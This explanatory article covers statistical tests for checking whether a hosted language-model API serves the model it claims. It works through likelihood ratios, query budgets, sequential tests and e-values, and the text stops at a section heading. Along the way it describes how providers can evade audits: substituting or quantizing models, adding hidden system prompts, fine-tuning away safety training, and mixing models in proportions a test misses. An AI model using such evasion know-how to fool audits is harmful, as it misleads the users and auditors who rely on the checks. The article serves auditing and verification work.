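# Testing whether a hosted language model is the claimed model from a small number of queries

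## What does it mean to test whether a hosted model is the claimed one?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Most users send their requests over the internet to a company that runs the model for them. They name the model they want in the request and pay that model's price for the reply. The name is only a string of characters, and nothing in the reply shows which model wrote it.

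A verifier, which can be a person or a program, tests a hosted model from outside by sending prompts and examining the answers for statistical evidence of whether it is the claimed model. The company offering the model is the provider, and each network address at which it offers one model is an endpoint. The claimed model is the one the provider says it serves, and the served model is the one that produces the answers. Some providers are relays, resellers that forward requests to models run by other companies. A probe is a prompt the verifier chooses for the test. Every request to the tested endpoint counts as one query, so sending one probe fifty times uses fifty queries from the verifier's budget.

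Asking the model for its name does not work. *TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mixtral-8x7B identified itself as BlenderBot 3.0 and OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as GPT-4, probably because their developers had trained them on other models' outputs. A provider can also dictate the answer with a hidden instruction, which was enough to make GPT-4 Turbo present itself as Claude. The evidence has to come from how the model answers other prompts, and the first difficulty is that no model answers the same way every time.

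### Why one differing answer proves nothing

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and starts the next step. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing that token, in the notation of *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), is

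$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens' logits differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $T=1$ and about 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.5$. In the limit as $T$ approaches 0, the software always picks the top token.

Even at temperature 0, answers vary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its documentation that results at this setting are not fully deterministic. *Log Probability Tracking* attributes the variation to the serving stack, meaning the software, hardware, numerical precision and settings that run the model. A server processes many users' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also run on different chips. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that exact repeats of a prompt at temperature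 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, while at temperature 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer.

A mismatch between two answers is no evidence of fraud, and a match is only weak evidence of honesty, because different models can give the same answer. When Gubri and colleagues asked several models for a random string of four digits, three of them (Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B) always wrote "1234".

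The distribution of answers, meaning how often each answer comes up over many repeats, does carry information. These distributions are far from even. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models simple requests, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. For the typical combination of model, request and language, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies. Models differ in which answer they give most often and in how often they give it, and a verifier can estimate both by counting replies.

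### What a provider might serve instead

The most obvious motive for substituting a model is money. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) includes a price list compiled in September 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs $2.00 per million input tokens and $10.00 per million output tokens, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. A relay that bills for Sol but forwards requests to Luna pays a twentieth of Sol's price. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) documents an outright swap on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, where an endpoint offered Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4.

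A provider can save money more subtly by keeping the right model but storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits each. This is called quantization, and it makes the model cheaper to run but shifts its answer probabilities somewhat. Auditors disagree on whether a quantized model is still the same model. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a developer's official low-precision release as the claimed model, while *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counts quantized variants among the substitutions to catch.

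Other changes have little to do with cost. A provider may fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or put a hidden system prompt (standing instructions) before every user's message. Zhu and colleagues worry about malicious fine-tuning and malicious system prompts, which can remove a model's safeguards. Hidden text is common. Parikh's one-line question used 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, so someone was adding a long passage to it. A provider may also watermark the output by biasing the choice of tokens so that it can recognise its own text later. Some deviations are mistakes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, mention providers that implement the sampling settings incorrectly.

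### The test

Statisticians have a standard procedure for deciding whether data fit a claim, and nearly all the work on hosted models borrows it. The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, here that the endpoint answers as the claimed model does. The alternative hypothesis is that it does not. Write $P(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the claimed model gives answer $y$ to probe $x$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ for the same probability at the endpoint. Then

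$$H_0:\ Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)\ \text{for every } x \text{ and } y, \qquad H_1:\ Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)\ \text{for some } x \text{ and } y.$$

Zhu and colleagues let $x$ range over all possible prompts. Miao and colleagues restrict $x$ to a fixed set of audit requests, which is closer to what any verifier can check.

Suppose, for example, that when the claimed model is asked for a random number from 1 to 10, it answers 7 in 70% of cases. The verifier sends this probe to the endpoint 20 times and counts the sevens. The verdict depends only on this count, which is called the test statistic. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, the count should be about 14, but it will vary by chance. The verifier therefore sets a threshold in advance and rejects the claim if the count is 10 or lower. By the binomial formula, the claimed model would produce a count that low 4.8% of the time, which is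 the test's type-I error rate, or false-alarm rate.

Now suppose the provider has substituted a model that outputs 7 only 40% of the time. Its count will be 10 or lower in 87.2% of tests, which is the test's power against this substitute. The substitute passes the other 12.8% of tests, and each such pass is a type-II error, or miss.

| | Verifier accepts the claim | Verifier rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
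| Endpoint serves the claimed model | Correct acceptance (95.2% in the example) | False alarm, type-I error (4.8%) |
| Endpoint serves another model | Miss, type-II error (12.8%) | Detection, at a rate called power (87.2%) |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the verifier rejects only at 9 or fewer sevens, the false alarm rate drops to 1.7% and power drops to 75.5%. Testers usually cap the type-I rate at a chosen level $\alpha$, most often 5%, and then look for the test with the most power under that cap.

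Many tests report a p-value instead of only a verdict. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the endpoint had returned 7 only 8 times out of 20, the p-value would be 0.005. Rejecting whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 keeps the false alarm rate to 5% or less. The probability that the provider is honest is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common cheating is. If 5 endpoints in every 100 served the 40% substitute, the test above would flag about 4 of them and 4 or 5 of the 95 honest ones, so about half the accusations would be false.

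Accepting a claim does not prove it, either. If a substitute returns 7 in 65% of its answers, the test has a power of only 12% with the same 20 queries, so the verifier would pass the substitute nearly nine times in ten. A substitute that returns 7 *more* often than the claimed model would pass almost always, since this statistic only detects a shortage of sevens. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that reports either "SAME" or "DIFFERENT", and defines "SAME" to mean only that the audit found too few discrepancies to exceed the reference's own noise.

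A rejection shows that the endpoint's answers differ from the claimed model's, but not why. Miao and colleagues note that answers alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from, for example, the right model with an undisclosed search tool attached. The size of the difference is also a poor guide to the cause. Gao and colleagues found some endpoints whose answers differed more from those produced by the developer's weights than an entirely different model's answers would have.

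### Opposite names for the same errors

Papers on this subject use "false positive" in two opposite senses. Fang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues treat "this endpoint is different" as the positive result, so their false positive is an honest provider wrongly flagged. In *SVIP*, by Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), the provider must return data from inside the model along with each answer, and the positive result is a successful verification. The false positive rate they report, below 3%, is therefore the rate at which substitutes pass. Gubri and colleagues also count finding the target model as the positive result.

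Bruckner takes his vocabulary from biometrics, the field concerned with recognising people by features such as fingerprints and faces. The verifier first "enrols" the claimed model by recording its answers. Comparing the model with itself is a genuine trial, and comparing it with another model is an impostor trial. Biometric papers such as *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) use the terms false rejection and false acceptance, and abbreviate the false acceptance rate as FAR. But *API-TAIL* (2026), a test for hosted models, uses FAR for its false-alarm rate, which corresponds to false rejection.

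| Source | Rejecting an honest provider (type-I error) | Accepting a substitute (type-II error) |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues; Miao and colleagues | False positive | One minus the true-positive rate |
| Sun and colleagues | False negative | False positive |
| Biometric usage | False rejection (FRR) | False acceptance (FAR) |
| *API-TAIL* | False alarm (FAR) | One minus power |
| Lu and colleagues | False accusation | Missed substitute |

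The following sections use "false alarm" or "type-I error" for the middle column and "miss" or "type-II error" for the right-hand column, whatever terms the original papers use. The papers also differ in their use of Greek letters. Zhu and colleagues use $\beta$ for power, while Sun and colleagues use it for the ceiling on accepted substitutes, so a $\beta$ of 0.9 would be excellent in the first paper and very poor in the second.

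The equal error rate, also from biometrics, is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. It is useful for ranking methods by a single number. But a verifier who wants few false alarms will use a different threshold, and *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* warns that a method with a low equal error rate can still accept many impostors at that threshold.

### What the verifier compares, and with what

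In the example, the verifier already knew that the claimed model answers 7 in 70% of cases. In practice, the verifier learns this from a reference, a trusted source of the claimed model's answers.

A local copy of the model is the most informative reference. If the developer has published the weights, the verifier can run the model, draw as many answers as the hardware allows without using any queries, and read the probabilities directly. This is impossible for closed models such as Claude. Even for open models, the verifier has to guess the endpoint's settings. In the *API-TAIL* experiments, the developer's own endpoint for one model turned out to penalize tokens that had already appeared in the text, and it passed the test only because the local reference included versions with such penalties.

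The usual reference for closed models is the developer's official endpoint. Using this reference changes the claim slightly. Fang and colleagues point out that they are fingerprinting a service rather than a set of weights, so an honest relay must also reproduce any hidden prompt or tool at the official endpoint.

The verifier can also store answers and reuse them. Miao and colleagues collect 1,000 answers to each of five probes once per model, and compare every later audit with that record. This keeps costs down, but the verifier has to keep using the same probes, and any fault in the source of the answers carries over into later audits. Parikh gathered reference answers through OpenRouter's ordinary routing, and later estimated that 17% of those for Mistral Small 3.2 had come from an endpoint that failed his test. The endpoint still failed after he replaced them with cleaner answers.

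Endpoints also differ in how much they reveal. Many return only text, and each text is one random draw from the distribution the verifier wants to know. Some also return the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the few most likely tokens at each step, perhaps the top five. A full probability vector has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, 128,256 of them for Llama 3, and in practice a verifier can get one only from a local copy of the model. The verifier can compare different kinds of output from the endpoint and the local copy. Zhu and colleagues, like *API-TAIL*, take plain text from the endpoint and use the local model's full probabilities to score how typical that text is. Log-probabilities avoid the randomness of the draw, but they are still subject to randomness in the serving stack. In *Log Probability Tracking*, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities varied over two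 weeks of identical one-letter prompts.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Verification means accepting or rejecting one named claim about which model is served, while identification means picking the best match from a list of known models. Parikh's method is a form of identification. It scores an endpoint's answers against the profiles of 94 models, so one of the 94 always ranks first, even if the served model is not on the list. Verification and identification can give different results for the same endpoint without either being wrong. Parikh compared 96 endpoints with other providers' versions of the same model and found that 22 gave detectably different answers, but 18 of those 22 still resembled the claimed model more than any other on the list. Some of the differences came from providers switching the model's reasoning mode on or off.

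Identification often follows a failed verification. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which presents a test called IRIS, first tests whether the endpoint deviates at all, then estimates what share of requests goes to another model, and then tries to identify that model.

Change detection uses the endpoint's own past answers as the reference. Gao and colleagues show that the same statistical test works here, with an earlier sample from the endpoint replacing one from the developer's weights. The verifier doesn't need a trusted copy of the model, so this approach is useful for closed models. But it can't detect a substitute that the endpoint has served since it opened, and it also reports a change when the provider corrects a mistake.

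## How many queries does a reliable verdict need?

The number of queries depends mostly on how differently the two models answer the probes and how much the verifier knows about the substitute. A verifier who knows both models' answer probabilities exactly needs the fewest queries. Suppose the claimed model answers "42" to a certain probe with probability 0.6, and the only possible substitute does so with probability 0.3. The verifier sends the probe repeatedly, treats the answers as independent draws, and records only whether each one is "42".

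### The best test against a known substitute

To weigh the evidence, the verifier divides the probability of the observed answers under the substitute by their probability under the claimed model. Statisticians call the result the likelihood ratio. With $P$ for the claimed model and $Q$ for the known substitute, the ratio after answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is

$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(y_i)}{P(y_i)}$$

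Every "42" halves the ratio, since 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and every other answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If 13 of 30 answers are "42", the ratio is 1.65, which slightly favours the substitute. If 14 are "42", the ratio is 0.47, which favours the claimed model. A verifier who rejects the claim whenever the ratio exceeds 1 therefore rejects it at 13 or fewer. By the binomial formula, the claimed model produces 13 or fewer in 4.8% of tests (false alarms), and the substitute produces 14 or more in 4.0% (misses).

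Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the one that rejects when the likelihood ratio is above a fixed threshold has the fewest misses. Each outcome the verifier treats as grounds for rejection adds its probability under the claimed model to the false-alarm rate and its probability under the substitute to the detection rate. In the example, rejecting on "13 out of 30" adds 2.7 percentage points of false alarms and 4.4 points of detection, while rejecting on "14 out of 30" would add 4.9 points of false alarms and only 2.3 of detection. The likelihood ratio is the detection gained per unit of false alarms, so the verifier should select the outcomes with the highest ratios first and stop when the false-alarm rate reaches its limit. Any other selection with the same false-alarm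 rate replaces some outcomes above the threshold with outcomes below it, which lowers the detection rate.

With only 10 queries, the best test is poor. Rejecting at a count of 3 or fewer gives 35% misses and 5.5% false alarms, just over the usual 5% limit. To stay within the limit, the verifier has to reject at 2 or fewer, which lowers false alarms to 1.2% but raises misses to 61.7%. The threshold can only move in whole numbers, and with so few queries each step changes the error rates a lot.

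### How fast the errors fall

For a single query, the relevant measure of the difference between two models is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0.3 in the example. The two error rates of any single-query test add up to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$, which is 0.7 here. The rule "reject unless the answer is 42" reaches this minimum, with 40% false alarms and 30% misses. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives the smallest achievable chance of a wrong verdict as $\sum_y\min\{\pi P(y),(1-\pi)Q(y)\}$ for a verifier who thinks the claim is true with probability $\pi$. In the example, this is 0.35 if $\pi$ is one half.

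The same reasoning applies to whole sequences of answers. At 30 queries the smallest sum of the two errors is 8.8%, so the distance between the two models' 30-answer sequences is about 0.91. The single-answer distance of 0.3 is not enough on its own to calculate that value. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes this by saying that total variation "does not tensorise", and uses another measure for repeated samples.

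Two pairs of models with the same distance per query can need very different numbers of queries. Suppose the claimed model outputs "42" with probability 0.6 and the substitute does so with probability 0.55, a distance of 0.05. Keeping both error rates at 5% then takes about 1,055 queries, by the normal approximation to the binomial. Now suppose that, on another probe, the claimed model never outputs "42" and the substitute does so 5% of the time. The distance is again 0.05, but a single "42" shows that the hosted model is not the claimed one, and 59 queries are enough to see one with 95% probability.

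The logarithm of the likelihood ratio explains the difference. Each answer adds a fixed amount to it, which in the original example is −0.69 for "42" and +0.56 for anything else. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, the logarithm falls by 0.192 per query on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If the endpoint serves the substitute, the logarithm rises by $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, which is 0.184. Evidence from several probes adds up in the same way if the answers are independent. An answer that one model never gives makes one divergence infinite, which is why the probe with the impossible "42" needed so few queries.

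Suppose the verifier holds the false-alarm rate at a fixed limit and uses every extra query to reduce misses. By a result called Stein's lemma, the miss rate then shrinks in the long run by a factor of $e^{-D(P\|Q)}$ per query, or 0.83 in the example. If the verifier wants both errors to shrink together, progress is slower, and the exponent is the Chernoff information:

$$C(P,Q)=-\min_{0\le\lambda\le1}\ \ln\sum_y P(y)^{\lambda}\,Q(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

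Here $C$ is 0.048, so each additional query reduces the errors by a little under 5%. The exponent gives only the rate of decline, so $e^{-nC}$ is not an estimate of the error after $n$ queries. At 30 queries $e^{-30C}$ is 24%, while the actual average of the two errors is 4.4%. At 60 queries that average falls to 0.8%.

For a budget, it is convenient to replace $C$ with the squared Hellinger distance, $h^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_y\sqrt{P(y)Q(y)}$, which is never far from it when the models are similar. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, give the known rule for a verifier who considers both hypotheses equally likely and wants an error probability of at most $\delta$:

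$$n\asymp\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{h^2(P,Q)}$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means "equal up to a constant factor". With $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 64 for the 0.3 substitute and 2,341 for the 0.55 substitute. Both are about twice the number of queries actually needed, but their ratio is right. For small gaps, $h^2$ grows with the square of the difference in probabilities, so a gap six times narrower needs about 36 times as many queries.

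| Substitute's probability of "42" | Queries | Reject at or below | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10 | 2 | 1.2% | 61.7% |
| 0.30 | 30 | 13 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.30 | 60 | 26 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.30 | 60 | 23 | 0.06% | 6.3% |
| 0.55 | 30 | 13 | 4.8% | 86.4% |
| 0.55 | about 1,055 | about 606 | about 5% | about 5% |

With 30 queries, the test detects the 0.55 substitute only 13.6% of the time. A provider could produce the same 0.55 by sending one request in six to the 0.3 substitute and the rest to the claimed model.

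Lowering the false-alarm rate takes relatively few extra queries. Going from 30 queries to 60 and rejecting at 23 or fewer cuts false alarms about eighty-fold and raises the miss rate slightly. An auditor who tests hundreds of endpoints, most of which serve the claimed model, will probably want a test like this.

When the two error limits differ, the number of queries needed can also depend on which model gives the rare answer. Suppose the verifier allows 0.1% false alarms and 5% misses, and only one of the models ever says "42", in 5% of its answers. If that model is the substitute, 59 queries still suffice, because an honest endpoint can never trigger the alarm. If it is the claimed model, the verifier needs 135 answers without a "42" before rejecting, to keep false alarms within 0.1%. Pensia and colleagues derive the correct query budget for unequal error limits in general, and show that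 the simple Hellinger rule can overstate it by a factor of up to $\ln(1/\delta)$.

### What it costs not to know the substitute

Most verifiers don't know $Q$. This matters less in the "42" example if the verifier can assume that a substitute says "42" *less* often. The likelihood ratio then always falls as the count rises, whatever the substitute's exact probability, so "reject at 13 or fewer" is the best 30-query test at its false-alarm rate against all such substitutes. Neyman and Pearson found that a single test is also best against all one-sided alternatives for the mean of a normal distribution, but not when the alternatives lie on both sides. A verifier who must also catch substitutes that say "42" too often has to split the allowed false-alarm rate between a low and a high threshold. Rejecting at 12 or fewer and at 24 or more keeps false alarms at 3.8%, but misses of the 0.3 substitute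 rise from 4.0% to 8.4%.

When a prompt has many possible answers, a substitute can differ from the claimed model in many more ways. Suppose the claimed model picks uniformly among 10,000 answers and the substitute picks uniformly among only half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, which is large. If the verifier knows which half, five queries are enough, because the claimed model's answers would all fall in that half only 3% of the time, while the substitute's always would. If the verifier doesn't know which half, no single answer helps tell the models apart, and the only clue is that the substitute repeats answers more often. Thirty answers contain 435 pairs, so the expected number of matching pairs is 0.04 for the claimed model and 0.09 for the substitute. Either model would nearly always give 30 different answers. After 500 queries the expected numbers are about 12 and 25, which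 a test can begin to tell apart.

Theorists of distribution testing have worked out how the number of samples needed grows with the number $k$ of possible answers. They fix an acceptable error rate, say one in three, and ask how many samples are enough to detect *every* alternative at a total variation distance of at least $\varepsilon$. The results below omit constant factors.

| What the verifier knows | Queries needed in the worst case | With $k=128{,}256$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
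|---|---|---|
| Both distributions | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 11 |
| The claimed model's distribution only | $\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,000 |
| Neither, only samples from both | $\max\left(k^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3},\ \sqrt{k}/\varepsilon^2\right)$ | 12,700 |

Here $k$ is the vocabulary size of Llama 3, so the last column applies to one-token answers whose distribution is completely unknown. The figures are orders of magnitude only. In the last row, the verifier also needs that many samples from the reference.

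When both distributions are known, the number of queries needed does not depend on $k$. The verifier can sort the answers into those that favour the substitute and those that favour the claimed model, then count them. Pensia and colleagues prove that reducing every answer to one bit in a well-chosen way increases the number of queries needed by at most a logarithmic factor. Avoiding the dependence on $k$ relies on choosing the right grouping, which requires knowing the substitute.

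These are worst-case results, and the worst cases are close to uniform distributions. Language models heavily favour a few answers, as Bruckner's counts showed, so only a small share of the possible answers matter. The theory is less reassuring for paragraphs of free text, because answers almost never repeat and the verifier has to compare some summary of the texts instead.

The verifier may also not know $P$ exactly, because it comes from a finite sample or because honest endpoints differ slightly. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* treats this as a test between two sets of distributions, following an approach introduced by the statistician Peter Huber in 1965. The verifier designs the test for the pair, one from each set, that is hardest to separate. If the claimed model's probability of "42" could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65 and the substitute's anywhere from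 0.25 to 0.35, the hardest pair is 0.55 against 0.35. By the normal approximation the budget rises from 27 queries to 64. (The exact calculation needs slightly more than 27, because of the whole-number steps.)

### Averaging yes/no verdicts

Some methods produce a verdict on every single query, and the verifier has to combine the verdicts. In the scheme of Sun and colleagues, where the provider returns data from inside the model with each answer, each query ends in a pass or a fail. Let $p_1$ be the probability that an honest provider passes one query, and $p_0$ the probability that a substitute does. The verifier sends $B$ queries, computes the fraction $\bar V$ that pass, and accepts the claim if $\bar V\ge\tau$. The theorem in the paper says that if the queries are independent and $p_0<\tau<p_1$, then

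$$\Pr(\text{false alarm})\le e^{-2B(p_1-\tau)^2},\qquad \Pr(\text{miss})\le e^{-2B(\tau-p_0)^2}$$

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. With a 5% error rate per query, a threshold of one half and 30 queries, both bounds are about $5\times10^{-6}$.

The threshold $\tau$ must lie between $p_0$ and $p_1$ because the observed fraction settles near $p_1$ for an honest provider and near $p_0$ for a substitute. As $B$ grows, a threshold inside that interval separates the two more reliably, while a threshold outside it makes one of the errors more likely. The "42" test is a case of this theorem, with "42" counting as a pass and a threshold of about 0.45, which lies between 0.3 and 0.6 but not between 0.55 and 0.6. A verifier who keeps that threshold fraction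 and sends 1,000 queries will therefore almost never detect the 0.55 substitute, even though a threshold near 0.575 would work at that budget. Choosing $\tau$ thus requires some idea of how often the closest substitute would pass.

The bounds hold for any values of $p_0$ and $p_1$, but they are loose. In the original "42" example, they require 67 queries to guarantee error rates of at most 5%, although 30 are enough. Normal approximations can instead greatly understate the error. For Llama-3.1-70B as the claimed model and Llama-2-7B as the substitute, Sun and colleagues use one to report a type-I error of $1.7\times10^{-49}$ at 30 queries, while the exact binomial value is about $10^{-16}$. Neither figure is realistic in practice, because both assume independent queries, and that assumption is far more likely to fail than either figure suggests. A bug in the provider's software could make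 every query fail at once, and a provider that caches answers could return the same draw thirty times.

Sun and colleagues also tested verdicts based on text alone, training a classifier on answers to 90,000 prompts to tell Llama-2-13B from six smaller models. On 10,000 further prompts, it wrongly rejected the genuine model's text 36.1% of the time and accepted the smaller models' text 58.9% of the time. They take this as a reason to demand more than text from the provider. By their theorem, however, averaging the classifier's verdicts over enough queries can still give a reliable answer, because it accepts the genuine model's text more often ($1-0.361=0.639$) than the smaller models' text (0.589). If the verdicts were independent and the substitute passed at the average rate, reducing both error rates to 5% would take about 1,000 queries, nearly the same as in the 0.55 example.

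### Looking at the results before the end

A verifier who pays for each query will be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks clear. With an ordinary p-value, this raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose the verifier plans 30 queries in the "42" example but also computes the p-value after 10 and after 20, and rejects as soon as any of the three is at most 0.05. An honest provider can now be rejected at any of three checks, and the false-alarm rate rises from 4.8% to 6.0%. The increase is modest only because whole-number counts make the first two checks stricter than 5%. For a two-sided test on normally distributed data, five equally spaced checks raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%.

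Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. An honest provider's count fluctuates around its expected value, and if the verifier keeps querying and checking, the deviation will at some point exceed any fixed number of standard deviations.

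Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, solved the problem for two known distributions. The verifier updates the likelihood ratio after every answer and compares it with two limits. For a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\beta$, the verifier

- rejects the claim when $\Lambda_n\ge(1-\beta)/\alpha$,
- accepts it when $\Lambda_n\le\beta/(1-\alpha)$,
- and otherwise sends another query.

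With both error rates set at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Six answers in a row other than "42" raise the ratio to 28.7, so the test ends in rejection. Five "42"s in a row lower it to 1/32, so the test ends in acceptance.

The average length of the test follows from the divergences. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, the logarithm of the ratio ends near −2.94 in 95% of tests and near +2.94 in the remaining 5%, so its average final value is −2.65. It changes by −0.192 per query on average, so the test takes about 13.8 queries. If the endpoint serves the substitute, the same calculation gives 14.4. Both figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last answer takes the ratio past the limit, so the true averages are somewhat higher. They are still about half of the 30 queries that the fixed test needs for similar error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error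 rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

Early stopping saves queries on easy cases, but an individual test can run much longer than the average. Wald's test also depends on the assumed substitute, as the fixed-length test does, so it doesn't help detect substitutes the verifier didn't anticipate. For example, it flags a model that says "42" 55% of the time in only about 12% of tests, because that model's answers push the ratio towards acceptance.

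### E-values

A newer approach drops the lower limit and lets the verifier stop, or carry on, for any reason at all. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, define an e-value as a nonnegative quantity computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The usual picture is a bet against the provider. The verifier starts with a stake of 1 and, before each answer, chooses how the stake will be multiplied for each possible answer, on terms that bring no expected profit if the provider is honest. The stake after $t$ answers is the product of the multipliers:

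$$M_t=E_1\times E_2\times\dots\times E_t,\qquad M_0=1$$

Ville's inequality says that an honest provider is unlikely *ever* to let this stake grow large:

$$\Pr\left(M_t\ge\tfrac1\alpha\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

The verifier can therefore look after every query, reject once the stake reaches 20, and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

The likelihood ratio is such a bet. If the provider is honest, each query in the "42" example multiplies the stake by 0.5 with probability 0.6 and by 1.75 with probability 0.4, so the expected multiplier is $0.3+0.7=1$. Against the 0.3 substitute, the stake reaches 20 after about 16 queries on average, again ignoring overshoot. Against an honest provider, the test has no built-in stopping point, so the verifier stops when the budget runs out and reports that the evidence was insufficient. If money for more queries becomes available a month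 later, the verifier can resume from the old stake. Resuming a test this way would be invalid with a p-value.

This freedom reduces the test's power somewhat. A verifier who ends up looking only once, after 30 queries, and requires a ratio of 20 can reject only at 11 or fewer. False alarms drop to 0.8%, well under the permitted 5%, but misses rise from 4.0% to 15.9%. Brannath and Fischer explain that classical designs try to use the whole false-alarm allowance, while e-value tests usually leave part of it unused in exchange for flexibility.

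The verifier doesn't have to know the substitute in advance, either. Each multiplier only has to be fair given what came before, so the verifier can estimate the endpoint's distribution from the earlier answers and bet on that estimate in the next round. The early bets will be poor, so learning $Q$ this way takes extra queries. Zhou and colleagues use bets of this kind to search AI systems for groups of inputs on which they perform badly, and sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. They test quality rather than identity, but the statistical method is the same.

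### A sequential test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, apply betting to language models directly. Their verifier sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the model under test, and a scoring program turns each answer into a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on all the earlier scores, tries to tell the two models' scores apart and places the bet. If $b$ is the baseline's score and $b'$ the tested model's, the stake is multiplied by

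$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The null hypothesis now allows the two score distributions to differ, as long as no permitted network's average output differs between them by more than $\varepsilon$. Under this hypothesis, the numerator's expected value is at most $1+\varepsilon$, which never exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the bet is still unprofitable on average and Ville's inequality applies. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives a test for any change.

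For the strict test, the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B to remove their safety training, saving ten versions along the way. They compared every version with its original on prompts known to provoke toxic text, in batches of 100 up to 2,000 prompts, and repeated each comparison 48 times. Even for the versions closest to the original Llama, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

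They also ran an ordinary two-sample test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, after every batch of 25 prompts to show that repeated testing raises its false-alarm rate. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, compared with at most 4.2% for the betting test. But each model had only 24 runs, so 8.3% is two false alarms, and a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce at least two about a third of the time. The mathematical argument against repeated testing with an ordinary test is sound, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

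Richter and colleagues derive the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from changes that the auditor considers harmless. Running the same Llama model with a higher temperature and other altered sampling settings shifted its toxicity scores by an estimated 0.0038. With that tolerance and up to 4,000 prompts, the test flagged all five versions of Llama that the team had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. As they raised $\varepsilon$ towards a version's estimated distance from the original, the test detected that version less often, as it should. In a second experiment they scored translations and set the tolerance at about 0.0072, the shift caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 8B from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. With larger models the worked examples caused a much bigger shift, which raised the tolerance to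 0.0604, and the test found no difference between Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B in 600 prompts. These are different models, but their translation scores were no further apart than one model's scores under two different prompts.

This test is a looser check of a provider's claim than the likelihood-ratio test. It can miss a substitute that scores like the claimed model on the chosen behaviour, and Richter and colleagues say it is not designed to find changes confined to rare inputs, such as hidden triggers. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also hard to estimate. In their check, the estimated distance between Llama and two of its altered versions kept rising as they trained the network on more data, until the data ran out. An auditor who estimates $\varepsilon$ from 1,000 prompts may therefore get a different value, and a different verdict, from one who uses 10,000.

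## How is the decision threshold set, and does it keep its promise?

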